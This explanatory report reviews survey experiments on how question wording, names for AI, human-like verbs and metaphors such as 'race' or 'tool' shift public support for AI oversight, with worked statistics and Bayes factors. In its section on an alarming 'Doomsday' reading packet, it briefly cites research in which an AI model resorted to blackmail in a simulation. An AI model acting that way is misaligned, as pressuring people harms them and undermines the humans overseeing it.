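# How wording, metaphor and messenger change public support for AI oversight: the experimental evidence

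## How an experiment measures the effect of words on opinion

AI oversight means binding or voluntary checks on the people who develop and use AI, such as safety standards, testing, licensing, pauses and bans. Policymakers learn what the public thinks of it mostly from single poll percentages, which depend partly on how the pollster worded the question. In the *National Tracking Poll* (2025) for TechNet, a trade association of technology companies, 71% of registered voters preferred a single national AI policy to fifty separate state policies. In the Institute for Family Studies' *Poll*, from the same month, 19% of voters supported Congress blocking states from regulating AI, and 57% opposed it.

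### What a poll measures

These two results can both be right. A voter may want one national policy and still object when Congress cancels state rules through a military spending bill, as the second question described. But we can't tell how much of the gap comes from wording, because the polls differ in too many other ways. TechNet offered two options and no "don't know", so every respondent counted for one side or the other, while 24% of the Institute for Family Studies sample were unsure. TechNet's respondents had also just answered questions about adversaries such as China winning the AI race, and about whether a single standard would keep American companies competitive. Different firms, Morning Consult and YouGov, recruited the respondents.

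A poll measures the share of a sample that gives a particular answer to a question, as worded, on a particular date and after any earlier questions in the survey. The margin of error covers only chance differences in who was sampled, not how a different wording would have changed the result. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of survey research, lists question wording, question order, response bias and the make-up of the sample among the things a reader has to check before believing a figure.

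### Random assignment

A survey experiment avoids this problem by drawing one sample and randomly assigning each respondent to see one version of a question or message. In the simplest kind, the split ballot, random parts of the sample answer differently worded versions of one question. Because assignment is random, the groups are similar in party, age and prior views on AI, and also in traits nobody measured. The date, polling firm and earlier questions are the same for everyone. Some chance imbalance between the groups remains, but it shrinks as the groups get larger, and its likely size can be calculated. Any difference in answers beyond that can be attributed to the wording.

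Random assignment is separate from random sampling. Many AI surveys use opt-in panels, which are pools of people who signed up to take surveys. Of 112 studies in a database that Dreksler and colleagues analysed, 43% recruited online samples with no quotas or adjustments, and only 18% used probability samples, in which everyone in the population has a known chance of selection. A split ballot on an opt-in panel still gives a fair estimate of how the wording affected those panel members. Applying that estimate to other people assumes that they would react the same way. This is usually a weaker assumption than that the panel's overall level of support matches the country's, but it can fail because panel members who click through without reading will react less to wording than attentive people would.

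### Equivalence frames and emphasis frames

A framing effect is the change in people's answers when an issue is presented one way rather than another. The word "frame" has had many meanings, and Druckman (2001) complained in *Implications of Framing Effects* that it tends to "evade precise and consistent definition".

An equivalence frame changes the wording but not the facts or the proposal. *Equivalence and emphasis frames* gives numerical examples, such as stating the same rate per 100 people or per 10,000. In an experiment on AI, half the sample might read that a model gives dangerous instructions in 1 of every 100 tests, and the other half that it does so in 100 of every 10,000. Both halves would then say whether the government should license such models.

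An emphasis frame stresses some considerations over others, so it changes a message's content as well as its wording. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, an experiment inside a nationally representative online survey, some participants read text presenting AI as social progress and others read text presenting it as a Pandora's box. Participants then answered questions about developing, funding and banning AI. The social-progress group reported more support for AI. Pictures of virtual assistants, personal robots or menacing film AIs had no effect by themselves, but they did change the effects of the texts.

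Only the equivalence frame can show that wording alone changes answers. One failure in 100 is the same rate as 100 in 10,000, so a respondent with a settled view should give the same answer to both, and a gap between the groups means that the phrasing moved some people. The Pandora's box text gives its readers a reason for caution that the other group did not get. If they become more cautious, they may be responding sensibly to that reason. The experiment still shows that the message works, but not that people's opinions were weakly held before they read it.

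The distinction is less clear in practice than in the definitions. A respondent may take the choice of "fails 5% of its tests" over "passes 95%" as a hint about what the writer thinks, so even arithmetically equivalent wordings can convey different information.

### The estimate and its standard error

Suppose a share $\hat p_A$ of the people who saw version A support a proposal, and a share $\hat p_B$ of those who saw version B. The estimated effect of the wording is the difference between the two:

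$$\hat D = \hat p_A - \hat p_B$$

A yes-or-no answer has variance $p(1-p)$, averaging over $n$ people divides that by $n$, and the variances of two independent groups add up. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the truth from chance alone, is therefore

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\hat p_A(1-\hat p_A)}{n_A} + \frac{\hat p_B(1-\hat p_B)}{n_B}}$$

If 1,000 people see each version, and support is 70% under one and 62% under the other, the difference is 8 points. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.70 \times 0.30/1000 + 0.62 \times 0.38/1000} \approx 0.021$, or 2.1 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 4.1 points, each way, so it runs from roughly 4 to 12 points. The wording almost certainly had an effect, but that effect could plausibly be half the estimate or one and a half times it. Readers who compare two poll numbers by eye tend to forget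 that the margin on the difference is wider than the margin on either percentage alone, which is about 3 points.

In TechNet's poll, after a reminder that states had considered over 1,000 AI bills that year, 958 respondents were asked whether they agreed that "individual states" should not be able to control AI development for the rest of the country. Another 1,020 were asked about "large states like California or Texas" instead. The two groups add up to the full sample of 1,978, which looks like a split ballot, though TechNet doesn't say how it divided them. Agreement was 64% in the first group and 60% in the second. If the division was random, the interval for that 3.9-point gap runs from about −0.4 to 8.2, so chance could explain it. Disagreement was 17% and 23%, and the interval for that gap, about 2 to 9 points, excludes zero. Whether an analyst finds that naming California and Texas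 had an effect therefore depends on which answer they count, which is a good reason for researchers to make that choice before they see the data.

### How many people it takes

Many effects of wording are smaller than 8 points, and small effects need surprisingly large samples. Power is the chance that an experiment will detect an effect of a given size if that effect is real, where "detect" means that the 95% interval excludes zero. Researchers usually aim for 80%. The number of people needed per version is approximately

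$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 2p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the size of the effect and $p$ the level of support around which it occurs. The 1.96 comes from the 95% interval and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For a 3-point effect near 60% support, the calculation is $7.85 \times 0.48 / 0.0009$, or roughly 4,200 people per version and 8,400 in all. Detecting an 8-point effect requires only about 550 to 600 people per version. Because $\delta$ is squared in the denominator, halving the effect quadruples the required sample.

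By the same formula, a survey of 1,000 people split into two halves has 80% power only for effects of about 9 points. With 1,000 people per version, a true 3-point effect would be statistically significant only about 28% of the time, because the estimate would have to exceed about 4.3 points. Small experiments that report a significant effect will therefore tend to exaggerate its size. A non-significant result from a small experiment is weak evidence of no effect, so some researchers use Bayes factors, which compare how well "an effect" and "no effect" predict the data.

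Comparing subgroups takes an even larger sample. To find out whether a message moves Democrats 3 points more than Republicans, a researcher whose sample is split evenly between the parties needs four times as many people, close to 17,000 per version.

All of these figures assume that every respondent counts equally. Pollsters usually give some people more weight than others so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age and education, and uneven weights reduce precision. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a margin of ±4.2 points for 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels, where the simple formula gives ±3.1. The wider margin implies that the sample carries about as much information as 540 equally weighted people. If weighting reduced precision as much in the worked example, its interval would widen to between 2.4 and 13.6 points, and the 3-point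 experiment would need about 7,700 people per version. The institute also states that it tested several questions in split samples, but its *AI Toplines* (2026), which lists the questions and results, gives no group sizes for the policy questions, so readers cannot calculate a standard error for the differences between wordings.

### Which answer the experiment compares

A wording or message can change one kind of answer without changing another. Reports on AI opinion often conflate five outcomes that should be kept separate.

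- Beliefs about AI are judgements of what it does or will do. In a Quinnipiac University poll of September 2026, which Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) covered, 53% of US adults thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives.
- Worry is a feeling, and people can worry about things they consider unlikely. In the same poll, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. That is not 73% who expect one.
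- Support for regulation in general leaves the content open, so each respondent can imagine a rule to their own taste. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put the share wanting more regulation at 66%.
- Support for a named rule attaches to something a legislature could pass. The AI Policy Institute described the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill to protect AI company employees who report safety risks, gave an argument on each side, and found 69% in favour and 14% against.
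- Political action means voting, donating, or writing to a representative. Surveys mostly get at it through stated intentions. In a poll by Demand Progress, an advocacy group that campaigns against a ban on state AI laws, 61% of Democratic voters said they would be less likely to support a Democratic member of Congress who backed such a ban. How many would really change their vote over it is another question.

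Researchers have studied what people know or think about AI far more than what they feel or do. Dreksler and colleagues found that 88% of the questions in their database were about knowledge or thoughts, 4% about feelings and 7% about behaviour. They also warn against inferring political behaviour from attitudes.

Attitudes to a concrete proposal can shift a long way with no visible change in beliefs about AI or in general support for regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* reports that opposition to a data center near the respondent's home rose 12 points in four months, to 61%, in a survey that ended in July 2026. Over the same period, the share expecting AI to affect the country badly stayed at 39%, and the share saying the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at 68%. An experiment in which a message raises worry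 by 10 points therefore doesn't show whether the message changes support for licensing.

Measuring several outcomes raises the chance of a false positive. If an experiment measures five independent outcomes and the treatment affects none of them, the chance that at least one reaches significance at the 5% level is about 23%.

### Asking before and after

In a pre/post design, researchers ask the same people the same question before and after a message. Without a control group, a change in their answers is weak evidence that the message changed opinions. TechNet repeated its question about a single national policy near the end of its survey, and support rose from 71% to 75%. In between, respondents went through many statements, mostly about the drawbacks of separate state laws, which may have persuaded some of them. But the second question also included the remark that "people change their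 mind over the course of a survey" and asked for a preference "after learning more", which may have encouraged respondents to change their answers. People also give slightly different answers when asked a question again, regardless of what happened in between.

A control group lets the researcher estimate how much opinion would have changed without the message. A random part of the sample answers both questions but reads nothing relevant in between, and the researcher subtracts its change from the change in the group that got the message. A control group is also useful when there is no first measurement. If support is 8 points higher after a hopeful text than after a frightening one, the hopeful text may have raised support, the frightening one may have lowered it, or both. The researcher needs a group that read neither text to tell which happened.

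The first measurement makes the estimate more precise. Much of the variation in answers comes from stable differences between people, and adjusting for each person's earlier answer removes it. If the two answers correlate at $r$, the variance of the estimate falls to about $1 - r^2$ of what it was. At a correlation of 0.8 that is 36%, so detecting a 3-point effect takes about 1,500 people per version instead of 4,200. But people who have just given an answer may stick to it, or guess what the researcher is after, and either would bias the estimate.

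## Names for the technology and human-like language

Experiments on labels suggest that respondents don't take "artificial intelligence" and "algorithms" to cover the same systems. If so, a pollster who replaces the first term with the second in a question about regulation changes the question's subject as well as its wording, and the swap is not an equivalence frame.

### What a label brings to mind

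In 2019 GovAI, a research centre that studies AI governance, published a survey of 2,000 Americans that included an experiment on names for the technology. Each respondent saw one of four terms, chosen at random: AI, automation, machine learning or robotics. They then chose which of ten applications used that technology. The term changed the answers for nine of the ten, including Google Search, Netflix recommendations and driverless cars. The difference was largest for industrial robots, and the only application without one was social robots. All nine differences remained significant after a Bonferroni correction, which makes the threshold for significance stricter in proportion to the number of tests. People who saw "automation" chose about one more application than people who saw "AI".

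Some of this is carelessness, since respondents who rushed through the survey were more likely to leave out items that obviously belonged, such as robots under "robotics". Still, people who want tighter rules for "automation" may be thinking of different machines from people who want them for "AI", so a poll that switches between the words may measure opinions about different things.

People also associate different qualities with different labels. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, ran two experiments with mostly British participants from Prolific, an online panel. In the first, 397 people each rated one of ten terms without learning what the system did. On five-point scales, "artificial intelligence" scored 4.01 for capability, against 3.71 for "automated system" and 3.44 for "sophisticated statistical model". Participants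 rated it less controllable than a "computer program" (3.52 against 3.91) and more human-like than most of the other terms. The choice of term accounted for 44% of the variation in how familiar the technology seemed, but 11% to 18% of the variation in complexity, controllability, human-likeness and capability.

The same participants also compared the system with a human at thirteen tasks, from forecasting the weather to diagnosing mental illness. Although they thought "AI" more capable in general, no other term's ratings on these tasks differed significantly from those for "artificial intelligence". The largest gap between any term and "AI" was 0.14 points on a five-point scale, about the size of its standard error, while the gap between the best-rated and worst-rated tasks was 1.8 points. Langer and colleagues suspect that the comparison with a human led participants to lump all the terms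 together as "not a human".

In the second experiment, 622 participants read about an employee called Chris, whose employer let a system make a decision about him without human involvement. The system either assigned him a machine part to check or evaluated his performance from recordings of his calls with customers. The researchers varied the term for the system, and some participants read about a human manager instead.

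The technology's name affected how fair and trustworthy participants found its use in the performance evaluation. On a seven-point scale, the average fairness rating was 3.00 for "artificial intelligence", 3.74 for "algorithm" and 4.05 for "sophisticated statistical model". Average trust ranged from 2.48 for "artificial intelligence" to 3.67 for "sophisticated statistical model". For assigning maintenance work, average fairness ratings were between 5.56 and 5.91 for all the names, with "sophisticated statistical model" the lowest. The name made no detectable difference to participants' answers to seven questions about whether the procedure was consistent, unbiased and open to appeal.

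The advantage of "sophisticated statistical model" over "artificial intelligence" remains statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction for fifteen comparisons (five other names on three outcomes), but the advantage of "algorithm" does not. The largest effect of a name on fairness, about 1 point, was much smaller than the 2.6-point gain for "artificial intelligence" when its task changed from evaluating Chris to assigning him work.

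Langer and colleagues tentatively suggest that people examine a technology's name more closely when they already dislike how it is used. If they are right, labels will affect polls on contested uses such as hiring or policing more than polls on shopping recommendations. They also speculate that the European Commission's "Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI" would have drawn less public attention had the title said "Trustworthy Computer Programs". That is plausible, but their participants judged a system at work, not a rule about it.

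GovAI came close to asking about a rule in a separate split ballot, where respondents said how far they agreed that "AI", "AI and robots" or "robots" should be carefully managed. Agreement did not differ detectably among the three versions (p = 0.146). On a scale with a maximum of 2, "AI" averaged 1.49 and "robots" averaged 0.09 lower (interval about −0.19 to 0.01). Since 82% of Americans agreed with the statement, and 52% agreed totally, a more alarming name had little room to raise agreement. The statement also didn't specify who would manage the technology or what they could forbid, so the result is little evidence of how the names would affect answers to a question about licensing or a pause.

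All of these results are dated. The two surveys came out before ChatGPT, when few people had knowingly used anything called AI apart from voice assistants, and "AI" probably means something more definite to people today.

*The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems* (Chacon, Montecino and colleagues, 2026) compared "algorithm" with "chatbot", among other terms, in two preregistered studies. In the first, 115 people chose between human advice and advice from differently named systems, for predicting stock prices and for judging romantic attraction. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned 568 people to a term and a task, and measured how far each person moved towards the advice. Someone who guesses a share price of 100, receives advice of 120 and settles on 110 has moved halfway, which is a weight of 0.5. Participants preferred "algorithm" and gave its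 advice more weight in both tasks.

Weight of advice is a better measure than most in this literature because it records what people did with the advice as well as what they said about it. But a preference for advice from an "algorithm" has no obvious implication for oversight. Someone could want lighter rules for algorithms because they trust them more than chatbots, or tighter rules because they think a more persuasive system needs them.

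### The case against human-like words

A larger argument, related to the one about labels, concerns the verbs used to describe AI. Anthropomorphic language attributes human capacities such as thinking or deciding to an AI system. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (Ibrahim and Cheng, 2026) analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found such terms widespread and growing in work on large language models.

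Critics think human-like language does harm by leading readers to overrate AI systems and by obscuring who is to blame when they fail. Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, argue that such wording can hide the limits of what they call probabilistic automation. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) argues that human-like wording in policy can shift perceived agency away from developers and the organisations that deploy their systems. For example, a sentence saying that a chatbot "decided" to give bad advice doesn't mention the company that built it. People who think this way might also see less point in rules aimed at companies.

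Both are claims about readers, so an experiment can test them. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough such experiment to date in *How Anthropomorphic Language Impacts Public Perceptions of AI*, with US residents recruited through Prolific between January and May 2026. They took three published articles on large language models and three on recommendation systems, the software that suggests films or products, and produced a version of each set in human-like language and another in plain language. Participants read seven or eight pages in one version and answered questions on AI before and after.

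The edits changed the verb, so that a model "thinks about" a problem in the human-like version and "processes" it in the plain one. They also changed who acts, so that "the model performs a task" became "the model is used to perform a task", which presents the system as a tool. In one article on language models, readers were told that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do" in the human-like version, or "the mechanisms behind them" in the plain version.

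This comparison is closer to an equivalence frame than a change of label is, because both groups read about the same systems and largely the same facts. The texts weren't perfectly matched, though. In the plain text on recommendation systems, companies used algorithms to influence what people buy, while in the human-like text "smart engines" did the influencing. Mentioning companies adds a little information, which critics say human-like language hides. If that matters, it should make an effect on blame easier to find.

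Hou and colleagues kept the 815 of 900 participants who answered at least seven of nine comprehension questions correctly. Four groups, totaling 718 people, read the human-like and plain versions. The other 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet of three articles on catastrophic risk, which the researchers included to check whether a text could shift views within one session.

### Thirteen outcomes and how to read a Bayes factor

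The questions covered who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether humans might lose control of it, whether it will replace doctors, teachers and other people, how far testing can make it safe, and whether it is good for society. None of the thirteen outcomes differed significantly between human-like and plain wording. Because that alone is weak evidence of no effect, Hou and colleagues calculated Bayes factors.

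If $H_0$ is the hypothesis that the wording makes no difference, and $H_1$ that it makes some, the Bayes factor is

$$BF_{01} = \frac{p(\text{data} \mid H_0)}{p(\text{data} \mid H_1)}$$

A value of 5 means that the results are five times as probable if the wording has no effect as they are if it has one, and a value of 0.2 means the reverse. By convention, researchers call values between 1/3 and 3 inconclusive, values from 3 to 10 or from 1/10 to 1/3 moderate evidence, and values above 10 or below 1/10 strong evidence.

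Before anyone can compute the bottom half of the ratio, $H_1$ needs to predict something, and "some effect" predicts nothing in particular. Hou and colleagues therefore specified how large an effect they would expect: a normal distribution centred on zero, with a standard deviation $\tau$ of one-eighth of the answer scale. On a five-point scale that is half a point. If the experiment estimates a difference $d$ with standard error $s$, the ratio works out approximately as

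$$BF_{01} = \sqrt{1+\frac{\tau^2}{s^2}}\;\exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{2s^2}\cdot\frac{\tau^2}{s^2+\tau^2}\right)$$

Views on whether AI is good for society became slightly more positive in all four groups. The increase was 0.13 points in both groups that read about language models. In the groups that read about recommendation systems, it was 0.10 with human-like wording and 0.05 with plain wording. Averaged over the two technologies, human-like wording made a difference of about 0.03 points. The standard error is about 0.05, judging by the results for each technology. With $\tau = 0.5$, the square root is about 10 and the exponential about 0.84, which gives a Bayes factor of 8.4. Hou and colleagues report 8.21.

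If human-like wording typically moved people by about half a point, a result this close to zero would be unlikely. A difference of 0.15 points would have given odds of almost 9 to 1 in favor of an effect. The probability that an effect exists depends on the reader's prior belief as well as the Bayes factor. A reader who started at even odds would now put the chance of no effect at 89%.

The table gives $BF_{01}$ for all thirteen outcomes. The middle column compares human-like and plain wording, pooling both technologies, and the last column compares the Doomsday readers' answers before and after reading. Numbers above 1 favour no effect.

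| Outcome | Human-like against plain wording | Before and after the Doomsday text |
|---|---|---|
| User's responsibility for harm | 6.67 | 4.83 |
| Developer's responsibility | 6.36 | 3.27 |
| AI system's responsibility | 7.32 | 2.21 |
| Humans losing control of AI | 7.14 | 1.47 |
| AI will match doctors | 4.93 | 2.25 |
| Would prefer AI to a doctor | 6.19 | 1.25 |
| AI will match teachers | 1.78 | 1.80 |
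| Would prefer AI to a teacher | 5.87 | 1.41 |
| AI will replace experts | 4.90 | 0.39 |
| AI can replace human contact | 3.82 | 1.94 |
| Average of the previous six | 9.17 | 7.01 |
| Testing can make AI safe | 7.96 | 0.027 |
| AI's effect on society | 8.21 | 0.0000068 |

In the pooled data, the evidence favours no effect of human-like wording on twelve of the thirteen outcomes. It is inconclusive on the other, whether AI will match teachers. For language models alone, the difference on that question came close to significance (p = 0.052), but one such result among thirteen outcomes is unsurprising.

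The rows on responsibility bear most directly on the worry that human-like verbs make people hold companies less accountable. Participants read short cases, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours, and ranked the user, the developer and the AI system by how much blame each deserved. If the worry were correct, readers of the human-like text should have shifted blame from the developer to the system. The results favour no shift over a shift, by factors of 6.36 and 7.32.

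However, the evidence is only moderate, and the count of twelve overstates it. The three blame rankings always add up to the same total, so any two determine the third, and another outcome is the average of six others. When Hou and colleagues analysed the technologies separately, fewer outcomes favoured no effect (seven for language models and ten for recommendation systems), and the rest were inconclusive.

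The results also depend heavily on $\tau$. Under a wide distribution, $H_1$ predicts big effects, so an estimate near zero counts heavily against it. When Hou and colleagues halved $\tau$, the number of outcomes that passed the threshold of 3 fell from seven to two for language models, and from ten to three for recommendation systems. They describe their results as generally consistent across the settings. This is true in that no setting gave even moderate evidence for an effect, but halving $\tau$ made most of the moderate evidence against one inconclusive.

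The default of one-eighth of the scale is also large by the standards of opinion research. For the yes-or-no questions, it is 12.5 percentage points, more than most wording changes shift poll results. With 718 readers, the margin of error on a question such as whether AI will replace experts is about 4 points either way. So the experiment provides decent evidence against large immediate effects but little evidence about effects of 2 or 3 points, which might still matter in a close vote.

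For the question about society, a confidence interval may be easier to use than the Bayes factor. It runs from about −0.07 to 0.13 points on a five-point scale, so human-like wording probably doesn't change people's general view of AI by more than that in one sitting.

Hou and colleagues also removed people who failed a comprehension test taken after reading, so the text itself could affect who stayed in the sample. Of the 200 people in each group, 38 readers of the plain text on language models and 25 readers of the human-like one were left out of the analysis, compared with 9 and 10 for the texts on recommendation systems. If the plain text on language models was harder to follow, its remaining readers are more attentive than those of the human-like text, and the two groups no longer differ only by chance. The two language-model groups already differed by 0.36 points in their view of AI's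 effect on society before reading. Subtracting each person's first answer removes that gap, but it wouldn't help if more attentive people also react differently to what they read.

### The Doomsday text

The Doomsday readers changed their views, so the null results weren't due to participants ignoring what they read. Their packet drew on a Center for AI Safety paper on catastrophic risks, a newspaper article about Geoffrey Hinton's warnings after he left Google, and Anthropic research in which a model resorted to blackmail in a simulation. After reading it, their view of AI's effect on society was 0.40 points more negative, and their confidence in safety testing was 0.32 points lower. The Bayes factors for these changes are about 147,000 and 37, respectively.

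Hou and colleagues compared these readers only with their own earlier answers. This design is weak because it has no control group, and because several of the questions changed in between, though the one on society did not. On safety testing, for instance, participants first judged whether tests could eliminate flaws or prevent hacking, and later whether tests could prevent misuse or false statements. A drop in the average might only mean that it was harder to be optimistic about the second set of questions.

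The other four groups can stand in for the missing control group because they answered the same questions and the researchers assigned everyone at random. In those groups, confidence in testing rose by 0.13 to 0.27 points. So the second set of questions wasn't harder, and the Doomsday readers ended up about half a point below where the change of questions alone would have left them. The gap on society is also about half a point.

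This comparison also shows an effect that the before-and-after analysis missed. The Doomsday readers' agreement on humans losing control of AI fell by 0.14 points, which Hou and colleagues class as inconclusive. The fall may reflect a change in the questions. Those asked before the text included whether AI can influence people's opinions, which is easy to accept, while those asked after it included whether humans may become unable to turn advanced systems off. Agreement fell further, by 0.29 to 0.75 points, among people who read the ordinary texts. Relative to them, the Doomsday readers were about 0.4 points more worried, a gap of more than four standard errors as far as one can tell from the published p-values. The gap is about 0.2 points relative to readers of the language-model texts alone.

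The ordinary texts were also about AI, and mostly upbeat, so some of these gaps may come from reassurance in the comparison groups. Still, changing the content moved opinion on society by around half a point, while changing the wording from human-like to plain moved it by 0.03. The treatments weren't equally strong, because the researchers chose the Doomsday articles to alarm, and a reader could easily overlook the edited verbs. Even so, a campaigner would do better to focus on what a text claims than on whether to write that models "think" or "process".

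After reading the alarming text, participants had a darker view of AI and less faith in testing, but their ranking of who is to blame for harm barely changed. The results favour no change for users and developers. No one in the experiment answered a question about regulation. Less faith in testing could make a person want a ban instead of mandatory tests, or give up on technical rules altogether.

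To test whether people pick up the language they read, Hou and colleagues also asked participants to describe a picture of a chatbot conversation before and after reading, and had a language model count the human-like phrases. For the language-model texts, they report a Bayes factor of 17.964 in favour of no difference between the two versions, far above anything in their survey results. They evidently meant 17.964 rather than 1.7964, because they describe it as strong evidence, which 1.7964 wouldn't be.

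A very wide prior may be producing much of this result. Under the formula above, a Bayes factor for no effect can't exceed roughly $\tau/s$, so a value of 18 requires a $\tau$ at least 18 times the standard error. For the survey answers on language models, the equivalent ratio was usually well under 10. Hou and colleagues list prior widths for the survey answers but not for the phrase counts. With both technologies pooled, the factor is only 2.893, which is inconclusive. The Doomsday readers used more human-like phrases afterwards, but the second picture showed a different conversation, which might have prompted those phrases.

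The sample limits how far these results generalize. Participants came from an online panel, 61% were under 40, 89% had used a chatbot, and the study excluded anyone with a computer science background. People who use these systems every week may have settled ideas about them that a few verbs won't change, and the experiment can't show whether years of headlines about what AI "wants" helped form those ideas.

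### The same question for products

Inie, Druga and colleagues tested whether human-like wording makes people trust a product more in *From “AI” to Probabilistic Automation* (2024). Two of the researchers, Inie and Bender, argued against such wording in 2026, so they are unlikely to have been hoping for a null result.

The 954 participants, mostly from South Africa and the UK, saw eight pairs of invented products, such as two tutoring apps or two drone systems, and had to pick the one in each pair they would trust more. One product in each pair, chosen at random, had a human-like description and the other had a plain one. Participants picked the product with the human-like description in 51.0% of about 5,000 choices when they thought of themselves as the user, and in 50.9% when they judged which product would give its users better results. Neither figure differs significantly from the 50%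 expected if wording had no influence.

The results behind this average varied somewhat between products. For personal assistants, participants chose the human-like description 56% of the time in the first round of the study. Inie and colleagues then ran a second round with new participants and other kinds of human-like wording, and the figure was again 56%. Plain descriptions did better for drones in the first round, but this didn't recur. Human-like wording therefore seems likely to have a small advantage for a few kinds of product, though the study found no general effect.

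This forced choice measures relative trust. Several participants said they trusted neither product and picked the one they distrusted less, which the percentages can't show. Two years later, in another country, Hou and colleagues asked people to rate AI itself instead of choosing between products, and reached much the same conclusion. Because the two designs are so different, their agreement makes it less likely that either result is due to the method used.

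The participants' comments also show that plain language can stop people from recognising a product as AI. The human-like description of an email assistant used the term "artificial intelligence", while the plain one used "automatic pattern matching". One participant who read the plain version had doubts about the assistant but wrote that they would trust it with their data "more than any AI". Another preferred a plainly described legal product because it "doesn't use neural networks". Both had concluded that the product was something other than AI, much as GovAI's respondents pictured different applications under different names. A pollster who replaced "AI" with "probabilistic automation" to avoid loading a question might find that some respondents no longer recognised the subject.

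### "Agent", "AGI" and "superintelligence"

The terms that matter most in current debates have been tested least. It is hard to find a published experiment that randomly varied the use of "AI agent", "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do most of what humans can) or "superintelligence" and then measured support for a rule.

The closest evidence on the word "agent" concerns whether a sentence's grammar presents the system as acting or as being used. Hou and colleagues' edits made the system an instrument that people use instead of the actor, with no detectable effect on blame or on fear of losing control. But the edits also changed the verbs, so the two changes could have had opposite effects that cancelled out. Inie and colleagues separated agency from the choice of verb. Descriptions in which a product "monitors" or "chooses" won 47% of choices in the first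 round, which covered vehicles and drones, and 55% in the second, which covered recommendations and personal assistants. This suggests that the difference came from the products, not the grammar.

Neither experiment used "agent" as a product name, which is how most people now encounter the word. An "AI agent" books flights or writes software with little supervision, so the name signals what the system can do. Respondents who want stricter rules for agents than for chatbots may simply be reacting to those abilities. Making AI a grammatical "instrument" had no effect, but explicit metaphors still might, because telling people that AI is a tool or a new species gives them much more information about how to think of it.

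The closest comparison for "AGI" and "superintelligence" again comes from GovAI. Its 2,000 respondents rated their support for developing AI and for developing "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do almost all economically important tasks better than a typical human. On a five-point scale centred on zero, average support was 0.25 for AI and 0.01 for high-level machine intelligence. Support for the more capable technology was therefore lower by 0.24, well beyond the margin of error of 0.04.

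But everyone answered both questions, and nobody saw the same technology under two names. Respondents may have supported machine intelligence less because they disliked the idea of machines that outdo humans, or because the phrase sounded ominous. They had also just rated ordinary AI, which may have encouraged them to mark a contrast. Both questions measured support for developing a technology rather than restricting it, and a respondent can be neutral on developing machine intelligence and still oppose a ban.

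The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that campaigns for a halt to superintelligence, polled 2,000 US adults in autumn 2025. It reported that 64% wanted no development of superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or no development at all. The poll was not an experiment, because it did not randomly assign some respondents to answer the same question about "AI" or "advanced AI". Its results therefore can't be used to separate the effect of the word "superhuman" from the effect of what the word describes.

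An experiment with two random assignments could test whether the word "superintelligence" changes support by conveying what the technology can do or in some other way. Half the respondents would read about "superintelligence" and half about "advanced AI". Independently of this, half would also read a definition, such as systems that outperform humans at nearly every mental task, and everyone would say whether they support the same named rule. If the gap between the names disappears among people who read the definition, the information about capabilities explains the word's effect. If the gap persists, the word has some effect beyond that information. With 4,000 respondents, this design could reliably detect an average effect of the name of a little over 4 percentage points. Checking whether the definition removes that effect would require many more respondents, because it means comparing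 two differences, each with its own error.

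## Metaphors for AI and what they do to policy views

Calling AI a tool, a new species or an echo of society compares it to something people already understand and encourages them to treat it the same way. Such metaphors could therefore change opinions, even though describing AI with human-like verbs made no detectable difference. There is little evidence that metaphors change what people want governments to do about AI, though political consultants have given advice based on this idea for about two decades.

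### From metaphor to remedy

The theory comes from George Lakoff and Mark Johnson, who argued in 1980 that people reason about abstract matters (the target domain) by borrowing from concrete ones (the source domain). *Narrative Frames* (Stone, 2026) applies the theory to AI policy.

Suppose a minister says that the country is in an AI race. Listeners apply what they know about races to AI, so countries become the runners, some level of AI capability becomes the finishing line, and the first country to reach it wins. They then carry over conclusions that hold for races, such as that a runner who slows down loses. Linguists call these conclusions entailments.

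Comparing AI development to a race highlights the features the two share, especially speed. It hides features that races lack, such as safety tests that benefit every competitor or an outcome that also harms the winner. The metaphor makes subsidies seem like the natural policy and a licensing requirement seem like an obstacle that only one competitor faces. Stone likewise warns that "race" stresses speed at the expense of safety and ethics.

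If the theory is right, people given the same facts but different metaphors should propose different remedies, even if they don't notice the metaphor. But a metaphor will lead listeners to the same remedy only if they agree on how to handle the thing AI is being compared to. Someone who hears "race" and thinks of the Olympics will want to win, while someone who thinks of the nuclear arms race may want a treaty.

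### What "tool", "species", "race" and "echo" imply

Matthijs Maas's *AI is Like…*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, lists 55 metaphors and analogies for AI and the policy concerns each one raises. "Tool" draws attention to reliability and engineering. The list has no entry for "species", "race" or "echo", but it includes similar metaphors. "Alien" suggests incomprehensibility and deception, and "next evolutionary stage or successor" suggests questions about humanity's long-term future. "Critical strategic asset", with nuclear weapons as the example, emphasises geopolitics and proliferation. "Mirror to humanity" presents AI's flaws as a reflection of society's.

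The table lists what each of the four metaphors implies about responsibility and regulation. These are inferences from what each metaphor compares AI to, and listeners may draw others.

| Metaphor | Who is responsible for harm | What to regulate | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | The user, or the maker if the tool is faulty | Misuse and product safety | Actions that no user asked for |
| Species | Whoever bred it or let it loose | Whether to create it, and how to contain it | The company's day-to-day control over training and sales |
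| Race | The competing governments and companies | The pace, either to win or to call the race off | Outcomes in which every runner loses |
| Echo | The society that produced the data, and the people who chose it | Training data, and uses in hiring or policing | Faults that come from the system's design |

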